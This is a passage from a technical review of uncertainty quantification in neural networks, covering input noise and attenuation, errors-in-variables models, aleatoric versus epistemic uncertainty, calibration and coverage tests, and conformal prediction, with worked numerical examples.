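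A network with a second output for $\sigma^2(x)$ could learn that the spread is 0.58 in one region and 0.3 in the other without representing input noise. *DeepUQ* compares such estimates with known values, adding noise to either the inputs or the outputs and calculating how much spread the input noise should cause. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose with the noise in every experiment, but it was miscalibrated in half of the deep-ensemble experiments.

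Even a well-calibrated estimate of this kind depends on the sensor that recorded the training data. If a new sensor reduces the input error from 0.1 to 0.01, the correct standard deviation where the slope is 5 falls to 0.30, but the network still outputs 0.58.

### Noisy training inputs flatten the function

Noise in the training inputs also changes the function that the network learns. For a line $y = \beta\zeta$, least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. Input noise leaves the covariance alone but adds $\sigma_x^2$ to the variance, so with plenty of data the estimate approaches

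$$\frac{\beta}{1 + \sigma_x^2/\sigma_\zeta^2},$$

where $\sigma_\zeta$ is the standard deviation of the true inputs. Noise a tenth as large as $\sigma_\zeta$ lowers the slope by 1%, noise a third as large by 10%, and noise of equal size by half. Statisticians call this attenuation. The number of observations doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help.

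Ting trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 points from the line $y = 2\zeta$. Its predictions shrank towards the mean by the amount the formula gives for a straight-line fit. Changing the strength of weight decay made no difference, so tuning the variance of a Gaussian weight prior is unlikely to solve the problem.

If future inputs will be as noisy as the training inputs, the flatter line is the best linear prediction of $y$ from $x$. When the noise is as large as the spread of the true inputs, switching to the correct slope doubles the mean squared error of the predicted function values, because the steeper slope magnifies the noise in each new input. The flatter line does harm when someone wants to know the true relationship, or when the noise changes. For example, a team might train on readings from a cheap sensor and then deploy a precise one. Gruber and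 colleagues see most use for a correction in this case.

With several inputs, the model can also put too much weight on the wrong one. Suppose two true inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the output equals the first. If the first is observed with noise of variance 1 and the second without noise, least squares gives them weights of 0.26 and 0.59, so the irrelevant input gets more than twice the weight of the one that determines the output. These predictions work only as long as the two inputs stay correlated.

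### Treating the true input as unknown

A Bayesian model can handle input noise by treating each true input as another unknown. Wright (1998) did this for neural networks in *Neural network regression with input uncertainty*. The method requires the modeller to describe the noise. For small, symmetric noise, the Laplace approximation gave the usual Bayesian error bar plus a term that depends on the input-noise variance. Wright also sampled the true inputs together with the weights, and so recovered the function of the noise-free input.

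Wright (1999) set out the framework in *Bayesian approach to neural-network modeling with input uncertainty*. In *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*, Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000) then applied it to a satellite radar system for predicting winds at the sea surface.

Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, combined the idea with variational inference. Errors-in-variables is the statisticians' name for regression with noisy inputs. Leaving out a term that doesn't involve the weights, their method maximizes

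$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\log \int p(y_i \mid \zeta_i, w)\, p(\zeta_i \mid x_i)\, d\zeta_i\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q, p).$$

This is the usual variational objective, except that the likelihood of each output is averaged over the possible true inputs, given the recorded input. With a flat prior on the true input, $p(\zeta_i \mid x_i)$ is a Gaussian centred on $x_i$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. For each training example, the algorithm draws five candidate inputs from this Gaussian, runs the network on each, averages the five likelihoods and takes the logarithm. Training takes about twice as long as usual.

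Averaging the likelihoods over candidate inputs before taking the logarithm lets the network fit an example well if even one plausible true input explains it, without flattening the function to suit all of them. Suppose the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the predictions from two candidate inputs are off by 0 and 0.9. Averaging the likelihoods first lowers the log-likelihood by 0.68 compared with a perfect fit, while averaging the logarithms would lower it by 2.25.

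### Why someone has to supply the noise ratio

The data often can't show how much of the noise is in the inputs. Suppose a large dataset has a variance of 2 in $x$, a variance of 2 in $y$ and a covariance of 1. At least three quite different lines explain it:

| Slope | Variance of true inputs | Input-noise variance | Output-noise variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
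| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If everything is Gaussian, these three models give exactly the same distribution for $x$ and $y$, so no amount of data can distinguish them. When Martin and Elster let training adjust both noise levels, the learned input noise often went to zero, as in the first row. They therefore fix the ratio $\delta = \sigma_x/\sigma_y$, which they call the Deming factor, and learn only $\sigma_y$. In the example, $\delta = 1$ leaves only the middle row. The modeller has to get this ratio from another source, such as a sensor's specifications or repeated measurements of the same thing.

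A curved function helps separate input noise from output noise, because input noise has a larger effect where the function is steep. From the variances of 0.34 at slope 5 and 0.09 at slope 0, we can solve for $\sigma_x = 0.1$ and $\sigma_y = 0.3$. This only works if the output noise is the same everywhere, because output noise that varies with the input can produce the same pattern on its own.

### What the correction does to the error bars

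To predict at a new recorded input $x^*$, Martin and Elster draw both a true input and a set of weights, and they split the variance of the function into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\zeta^*}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{w}(f(\zeta^*; w))\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\zeta^*}\big(\mathbb{E}_{w}[f(\zeta^*; w)]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The aleatoric term here is the effect of the input noise. The predictive variance also includes $\sigma_y^2$ if the goal is to predict a noisy measurement of $y$ rather than the underlying value of the function. In the standard model, leaving out $\sigma_y^2$ would leave only the epistemic term.

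They tested this on a one-input curve shaped like a Mexican hat, with 300 training points and output noise of 0.3. Its steepest slope is about 5.5, so it closely resembles the earlier example. A second function had five inputs and 100,000 training points. Both models used Monte Carlo dropout, and the table shows the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the function's true, noise-free value, averaged over 20 training runs.

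| Input noise | One input: standard model | One input: errors-in-variables | Five inputs: standard model | Five inputs: errors-in-variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The difference would not have shown up in prediction error. At input noise of 0.10, both models had an error of 0.38 on the one-dimensional curve. On the five-dimensional function, the errors-in-variables model had a slightly higher error than the other model (0.85 against 0.80), although its intervals contained the truth nearly twice as often.

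The standard model's intervals contain only weight uncertainty, so the table mostly shows how much they miss by leaving out input noise. The corrected intervals are still too narrow when the noise is large. Neither model captured the peak of the Mexican hat, which is partly unavoidable because an input recorded at the peak may come from a true input on either side, where the curve is lower. With input noise of 0.07, the true curve averages 0.89 over those inputs, compared with 1 at the peak, so even a network that had learned the curve exactly would predict too little there.

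The experiment was also easier than most real problems because Martin and Elster had added the noise themselves. They set the ratio to 0.30 when the true value was 0.33. For a dataset of 1,599 wines, where the true ratio is unknown, they compared test error across ratios and suggested 0.6. A ratio of 1 gave only slightly higher test error, but wider error bars than the standard model. Test error is a poor way to choose the ratio because it barely depends on the ratio, while coverage depends on it heavily.

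Martin, Elster and Faller (2023) extended the approach to image classification, where modelling input noise could improve predictions significantly. Modelling this noise also increased the reported uncertainty in their regression examples.

### The prior on the true inputs

An errors-in-variables model needs a second prior, for the true inputs. Martin and Elster use a flat one in their experiments, but they also give the result for a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\lambda_\zeta^2$. The most probable true input is then

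$$\frac{x}{1 + \sigma_x^2/\lambda_\zeta^2}.$$

This is the same attenuation factor, now applied to the input instead of the slope. For a linear function, if $\lambda_\zeta$ matches the real spread of the inputs, the model can learn the correct slope and still make the best prediction from a noisy reading.

Suppose the true input $\zeta$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the input noise also has standard deviation 1, and the function is $2\zeta$. For a recorded input of 3, a flat prior on $\zeta$ gives a prediction of 6 with a standard deviation of 2, while the Gaussian prior gives 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41. The Gaussian prior is right on average, because a reading three standard deviations from the mean of the true inputs is more likely to contain a large error than to be accurate.

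Unlike a prior on a weight, a prior on the true inputs describes something a modeller can look up. For example, people know roughly how blood pressure varies in a population. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the recorded inputs also gives an estimate of the true inputs' variance.

Ting takes a simpler route that is not fully Bayesian. The method, LatentNN, treats every true input as a parameter and adjusts it during training along with the weights, by minimizing

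$$\sum_i \frac{\big(y_i - f(\zeta_i; w)\big)^2}{\sigma_y^2} + \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \zeta_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}.$$

The second term keeps the true inputs close to the recorded ones. The modeller has to supply both noise levels. On the line $y = 2\zeta$, with noise as large as the spread of the inputs, an ordinary network's predictions covered about half the true range, and LatentNN's covered nearly all of it. With three correlated inputs at the same noise level, the ordinary network covered 20% of the range and LatentNN covered 70%.

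Ting tuned LatentNN to bring this share as close to 100% as possible on validation data, but tuned the ordinary network for low prediction error. The comparison therefore shows that LatentNN can undo the flattening, but not that it predicts better from noisy inputs. LatentNN also gives no error bar, because it estimates a single value for each true input.

Fitting one unknown per observation can also leave the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights wrong however much data there is, because each new observation adds another unknown. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) discusses this problem in some models where each data point has its own hidden variable. Averaging over the true inputs, as Martin and Elster do, is one way to avoid it.

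### Giving the network the noise level as an input

Another approach is to give the network the noise level of each input and let it learn how that noise should affect its predictions. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) built networks with two input channels, one for the mean of the data and one for its standard deviation. They trained the networks at one noise level, then raised the standard deviation input and checked whether the predictions became less confident.

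The first task was to separate two interleaved half-circles of points. The models were trained at a noise level of 0.2 and tested at levels up to 2. As the noise increased, confidence fell clearly for deep ensembles and for Flipout, an efficient form of mean-field variational inference. It hardly changed for Monte Carlo dropout or for DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of random units. The results on clothing images were similar.

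Most methods learned to ignore the noise channel when trained on five noise levels instead of one. The text and a figure caption differ on whether the exception was Flipout or the ensemble. On a regression problem, Flipout's output varied with the stated noise according to the text, but was barely sensitive to it according to a caption.

The design of the experiment may explain these results better than any property of the methods. According to the description of the set-up, the mean channel received the clean data, and the noise channel received random numbers drawn with the stated standard deviation, about half of them negative. The clean input already contained all the available information about the label, so the best prediction ignored the noise channel. Learning to ignore it after training on five noise levels was therefore correct.

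The fall in confidence after training at a single noise level probably has a different cause. At a noise level of 2, the values in the noise channel are ten times as large as those in training, and members of an ensemble tend to disagree on any kind of unfamiliar input. This would also explain why training on a wider range of noise levels removed most of the effect.

A fairer test would add noise of the stated size to the mean channel. Suppose two equally common classes have true inputs of −1 and 1, and the recorded input is 1. The probability of the second class is

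$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2/\sigma_x^2}},$$

which is 99.97% for input noise of 0.5, 88% for noise of 1 and 62% for noise of 2. A network that saw many such examples at different noise levels would have to use the noise channel to predict well. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich took the two-channel design from Rodrigues and colleagues, whose networks did classify better with the extra information than without it.

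A modeller who knows the noise level can also account for it without changing the network, by drawing many inputs around the recorded one and averaging the predictions. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) replaces this sampling with a first-order approximation that gives a formula for the output distribution when both the inputs and the weights are uncertain.

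Accounting for input noise matters most for networks that predict a sequence by feeding each output back in as the next input, because an error in one step becomes input noise for the next. If each step has slope 1.1, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.67 after 20 steps, even if the steps add no error.

However, passing noise through a network at prediction time doesn't correct a function that noisy training data have already flattened. *DnNP* (2026) examines this problem for neural processes, which, like prior-fitted networks, receive a whole dataset as input and predict new points. The experiment drew functions from a Gaussian process and added noise to the inputs of the observed points. As the noise grew, the average prediction of an ordinary neural process moved further from the true function, even though its training data had the same noise. A version designed to remove the noise had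 a better likelihood than the ordinary one at all five noise levels.

An ideal neural process trained on data with realistic input noise would make the Bayesian prediction for noisy inputs, and no method could beat it on average. The ordinary neural process did worse than this, so training on realistic noise is not always enough.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Input noise is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. More data of the same kind can't remove it, which makes it aleatoric. But averaging four independent readings of the same input halves the error, and in the earlier example this reduces the spread at slope 5 from 0.58 to 0.39. Gruber and colleagues make the same point about a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who knows nothing about the throw but would be predictable to someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity. *Uncertainty quantification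 for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore calls the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

Even within one model, the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance can depend on the order of the calculation. In the earlier one-slope model with prior variance 1, the slope has mean 1 and variance 0.5. If a new recorded input of 3 has noise with variance 1, the formula of Martin and Elster gives an epistemic variance of 5 and an aleatoric variance of 1. Averaging over the weights last, as in the standard decomposition, instead gives 4.5 and 1.5.

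The total is 6 either way. The disputed 0.5 is the variance of the slope multiplied by the variance of the input noise, so it would be zero if either variance were zero. Learning the slope exactly would remove it, which is an argument for calling it epistemic.

Estimates from real networks also mix the two kinds of uncertainty because a network that learns its own noise level includes any error it can't fit in that level. In Martin and Elster's experiment on the Mexican hat, the learned output noise stayed above the true value of 0.3 for every ratio of input to output noise they tried, which they attribute to the model's imperfect fit. It also fell as they assigned more noise to the inputs. The reported "aleatoric" uncertainty therefore combined output noise, input noise and model error, in proportions that depended on the ratio they chose.

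Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods for separating the two kinds. They took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated the outputs from known priors, so they could calculate the correct posterior. For squared error, they define the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction as

$$\text{variance of the correct posterior} + (\text{prediction} - \text{mean of the correct posterior})^2.$$

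The second term accounts for a network that is confidently wrong, for example because of a bad prior. Suppose slopes in the one-slope model have a true variance of 1, but the modeller assumes 0.01. At $x = 3$ the model predicts 0.06, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.30. The correct posterior has mean 3.00 and variance 4.5, so the epistemic uncertainty by this definition is $4.5 + (3.00 - 0.06)^2 = 13.1$, a standard deviation of 3.6.

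Most of the 17 methods tracked the first term better than the sum, so they missed the bias of their predictions. The two that came closest to the correct values both combine a neural network or another learned representation with a Gaussian process. The benchmark generates each output from the recorded input, so it can't show how the methods handle input noise.

Other studies look at whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes how epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, leaving the total almost entirely aleatoric. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports correlations between the two estimates on three regression datasets, treats values near zero as a sign of good separation, and finds that its own method has the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation.

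A low correlation is weak evidence, though, because a network that reported random numbers as its epistemic uncertainty would also have a correlation close to zero. The true quantities can also be correlated, for instance if the instruments are worst in conditions where measurements are rare.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses a more convincing check. It trains separate parameters for each kind of uncertainty, with prediction error as the target for the epistemic part and persistent label ambiguity as the target for the aleatoric part. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making predictions worse. The aleatoric estimates also followed disagreement among human annotators, while the epistemic estimates responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data.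 Training requires a measure of ambiguity, such as several labels for the same example. For input noise, the equivalent would be several recordings of the same input, which most datasets don't have.

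## How to test whether the uncertainty is meaningful

An error bar can be coherent, calibrated or useful. It is coherent if it follows from the stated prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule. It is calibrated if events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. It is useful if people who act on it make better decisions. An error bar can have one of these properties without the others, so testing for one gives little evidence about the rest.

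### Coherent but not calibrated

In the one-slope model with prior variance 1 and one observation at $x = 1$, the exact 90% credible interval, which holds 90% of the posterior probability, is the posterior mean plus or minus 1.16. The table gives the share of these intervals that contain the true slope when we repeat the experiment many times with the same slope and new noise each time.

| True slope | Share of 90% credible intervals containing it |
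| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

The prior pulls every estimate halfway to zero, which helps when the slope is small and hurts when it is large. If we draw the slopes from the prior instead of fixing one, the average coverage is exactly 90%. *SICRET* (2022), a paper on supernova cosmology, states the general result that an exact posterior has perfect coverage averaged over the prior and the data, but not necessarily at one fixed true value.

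Someone who knows that slopes of 3 are common has reason to object, but someone who believes the prior does not, because under the prior such slopes should almost never occur. When Gelada and Buckman demand that Bayesians show their priors are good, they are in effect asking for evidence about frequencies like this.

Coverage averaged over the prior is a good test of the computation. A modeller can draw weights from the prior, simulate data, run the approximate inference and count how often the intervals contain the true value. Coverage below the nominal level means the approximation is bad, but adequate coverage doesn't show that the prior is realistic, because the data were simulated from that prior.

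### Calibration error, log-likelihood and coverage

For classifiers, the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and makes 40 with 70% confidence and gets 30 right (75%). The error is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. With a single bin for all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 85% and the accuracy 81%, so the error falls to 0.04. Valdenegro-Toro notes that the modeller has to tune the number of bins by hand.

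A model can have zero calibration error and still not be useful. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. One model gives every patient a 10% chance of illness. Another gives a 45% chance to 200 patients, of whom 90 are ill, and a 1.25% chance to the other 800, of whom 10 are ill. Both models have zero calibration error. If treatment costs 1 and an untreated illness costs 5, a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of illness exceeds 20%. With the first model, the doctor treats nobody, at a total cost of 500. With the second, the doctor treats 200 people and misses 10 who are ill, at a total cost of 250.

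The log-likelihood, averaged over patients, is −0.33 for the first model and −0.19 for the second, so it does distinguish them. However, one very bad prediction can dominate the average, since an outcome with a stated probability of 0.0001 has a log-likelihood of −9.2.

For numerical outputs, coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If 41 of 50 nominal 90% intervals contain it, coverage is 82%. With only 50 cases, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a fault. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a method could achieve coverage trivially by always including every possible answer, so coverage needs to be read together with interval width. The interval score combines the two, and lower is better. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the interval misses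 the true value. An interval of width 4 that contains the value scores 4, and one of width 2 that misses by 0.2 scores 6.

### Why familiar test data say little about the prior

Most papers compute these scores on held-out data that resemble the training set, where the prior matters least. In the one-slope model with 100 observations at $x = 1$, the function at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that left out epistemic uncertainty would have 89.8% coverage there instead of 90%. With about 31,000 test points, that shortfall would equal one standard error.

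Simulated data give a much sharper test because the true function is known. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) proposes fixing a true function and a noise variance, then simulating the outputs many times and refitting the model each time. The tester counts how often the interval contains the truth at each input. The tester can also check intervals for the function separately from intervals for a new noisy output, which real data don't allow. Martin and Elster's coverage figures for noisy inputs came from a test of this kind.

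The tester still has to choose the function. If the function is drawn from the model's own prior, an exact posterior passes by construction, so the function should come from somewhere else, such as a physical simulator.

Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, fitted Bayesian networks by Monte Carlo sampling to ten standard test functions. Coverage of the nominal 90% intervals ranged from 75% to 92.5% and averaged 86%. Gibson's alternative, which reweights the training data at random, also averaged 86% but ranged more widely, from 70% to 97.5%. The Bayesian networks' shortfall is modest, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the prior or the sampler caused it.

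### When credible sets for networks contain the truth

In small models, more data brings an interval's coverage closer to its stated level. When the true slope is 3, the 90% interval contains it 25% of the time with one observation and 89% of the time with 100. Arbel and colleagues explain that Bayesian and frequentist goals align in this way when a model has fewer parameters than observations, which is not true of most neural networks.

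Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, proved a theorem for a restricted kind of network. They train an ordinary network on half the data, replace its last layer with new weights that have a prior, and compute the posterior from the other half. They then form a credible ball, which contains all functions within a certain distance of the posterior mean, with the distance chosen so that the ball holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. If we multiply the radius by a large enough constant times $(\log n)^3$, the ball contains the true function with probability as close to 1 as we like when the sample size $n$ is large. The ball also stays close to the best possible size.

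The theorem assumes that the modeller knows how smooth the function is, that most of the network's weights are zero, and that training comes close to the best fit. It also assumes that the last hidden units compute nearly unrelated functions. This last assumption is needed because, if the network's output is never negative, adding a layer with a single unit just before the output leaves the function unchanged but reduces the last layer to one weight. A posterior over that weight alone would be far too confident.

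Franssen and Szabó then simulated data from two known functions of one variable, dropping the assumptions about zero weights and unrelated units. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the ball contained the true function.

| Radius multiplied by | First function, 1,000 observations | First function, 50,000 | Second function, 1,000 | Second function, 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
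| 1 (the actual credible ball) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 89.3% | 92.8% | 83.4% | 0.3% |
| $\log n$ | 95.1% | 100% | 93.4% | 100% |

The uninflated ball never contained the true function. On average, the posterior mean was two to four times as far from that function as the reported size of the ball. One reason must be that the posterior treats the hidden features as fixed, so it leaves out any error in them. Inflating the ball by $\log n$ works, but this is a large factor, 6.9 for 1,000 observations and 10.8 for 50,000, and at 50,000 it makes the ball larger than necessary.

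A prior on all the weights would include uncertainty about the features, but it has no general guarantee either. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) warns that a network's credible ball can be narrow and badly off-centre, but proves coverage for an enlarged ball over a fixed class of functions.

### Split conformal prediction

Critics of the Bayesian approach ask why anyone should rely on such theorems when a simpler method guarantees coverage for any model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) objects that Bayesian networks need "many unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions to provide coverage". The alternative is conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. The split version takes four steps:

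1. Set aside some examples, say 99, as a calibration set, and train any model on the rest.
2. For each calibration example, compute an error score such as $|y - f(x)|$.
3. Sort the scores. For a 90% target, take the one in position $0.9 \times (99 + 1) = 90$, counting from the smallest, and call it $q$.
4. For a new input $x^*$, report the interval $f(x^*) \pm q$.

The proof is by counting. With the new example's score, there are 100 scores in all. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true output when that rank is at most 90, which happens 90% of the time. This result doesn't depend on the prior, the noise distribution or the quality of the model, although a bad model gives a large $q$.

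*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) found that conformal methods achieved the expected coverage on 13 prediction targets, including molecular properties and people's ages in photographs, but most of the networks that estimate their own noise level did not.

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage from a particular set of $n$ calibration examples varies around the target with variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 99 examples and about 1 with 999.

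The conformal coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. In the input-noise example with a steep and a flat region, a constant half-width $q$ fails in the same way as a single noise level. If the model predicts the mean correctly, $q$ settles at about 0.77, and the intervals contain 81% of outputs in the steep region and 99% in the flat one. Deliu and Liseo (2025) report in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* that, without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage at every input only if its intervals have unlimited length.

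The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new one would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a model's slope is wrong by 0.5 and the noise has variance 1. Calibration at $x = 1$ gives intervals with half-width $q = 1.84$ and 90% coverage. The same intervals have 63% coverage at $x = 3$, where the model is wrong by 1.5. *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) reports the same failure in experiments where the new data came from a different domain. So conformal prediction loses its guarantee on unfamiliar inputs, which is where the prior has most influence on a Bayesian error bar.

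### The Bayesian replies

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* against relying on conformal prediction, on the grounds that a Bayesian model doesn't need exchangeable data because it can represent dependence across space and time explicitly. That is true, but the model of the dependence and its prior then have to be roughly right.

Papamarkou and colleagues' argument about decisions seems stronger to me. Errors often have unequal consequences, and a probability lets people weigh them. If a patient has a 45% chance of illness, a 90% prediction set would normally contain both "ill" and "healthy", which doesn't tell a doctor who treats above 20% whether to treat. They add that a model's uncertainty over its predictions can justify waiting for more data.

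But this holds only for probabilities that are close to the truth. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) trained a Bayesian network on skin images by variational inference and averaged 100 posterior samples per prediction. The resulting prediction sets did not achieve the target coverage and had a higher average decision loss than conformal sets. Applying the conformal step to the Bayesian probabilities corrected both problems. The experiment did not include exact Bayesian inference, so the result is evidence against the variational approximation more than against exact inference.

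### A Bayesian score with a conformal guarantee

The conformal proof works for any score, so a modeller can easily combine the two methods by dividing each error by the Bayesian model's predictive standard deviation before sorting. In the example with a steep and a flat region, a model with correct standard deviations would give half-widths of 0.96 and 0.49, with 90% coverage in both regions. The average half-width would be 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the constant interval.

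Another score is the negative predictive density, which is higher for less probable outputs. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) proves that the guarantee still holds if the posterior is computed from only the training data.

Peter Hoff proved that, under some conditions, the Bayesian score gives the smallest prediction sets on average over the prior, among conformal procedures with at least the same coverage. His result concerns full conformal prediction, which holds no data back for calibration. This method adds each candidate output to the data in turn and keeps the candidates whose scores are not unusually high.

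Deliu and Liseo compared ordinary Bayesian prediction intervals with conformal ones under several priors, including strong priors that conflicted with the data. They simulated 20 counts, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a 70% chance of success, and used a model with an exact posterior to build 90% intervals for the next count. Under Jeffreys' prior, the two kinds of interval did about equally well. Under the strong conflicting priors, the Bayesian intervals contained the next count less than 90% of the time. The conformal intervals contained it more than 90% of the time under every prior, and they were narrowest when the prior's mean was near 70%.

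A wrong prior can then make the intervals much wider, but it doesn't reduce their coverage. Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026) measured this widening in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* by predicting age from photographs. They trained a random forest on features of faces aged 18 to 50, then calibrated and tested it on faces over 50, so the calibration and test sets still matched. They put the prior on the forest's average error, which a modeller can have an opinion about, rather than on weights. The table gives the width of 90% intervals.

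| Treatment of the average error | Ages 18–50, 10 calibration faces | Over 50, 10 calibration faces | Over 50, 50 calibration faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume it is zero | 3.39 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Gaussian prior centred on zero, fixed strength | 3.45 | 5.02 | 4.68 |
| Heavy-tailed prior centred on zero | 3.44 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| No prior, estimate from calibration faces | 3.63 | 2.92 | 2.46 |

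The fixed prior has the same weight as the calibration data, so the centre of the interval moves only halfway to the observed average error. The heavy-tailed prior has less influence when the data contradict it. On familiar ages, it is slightly better than having no prior, and by 50 calibration faces the four methods perform practically equally on those ages.

Since the conformal step fixes the coverage, a modeller can compare priors by the width of the resulting intervals. But this comparison, like the marginal likelihood, can't help choose the prior on a weight that doesn't affect the model's predictions on the available data.
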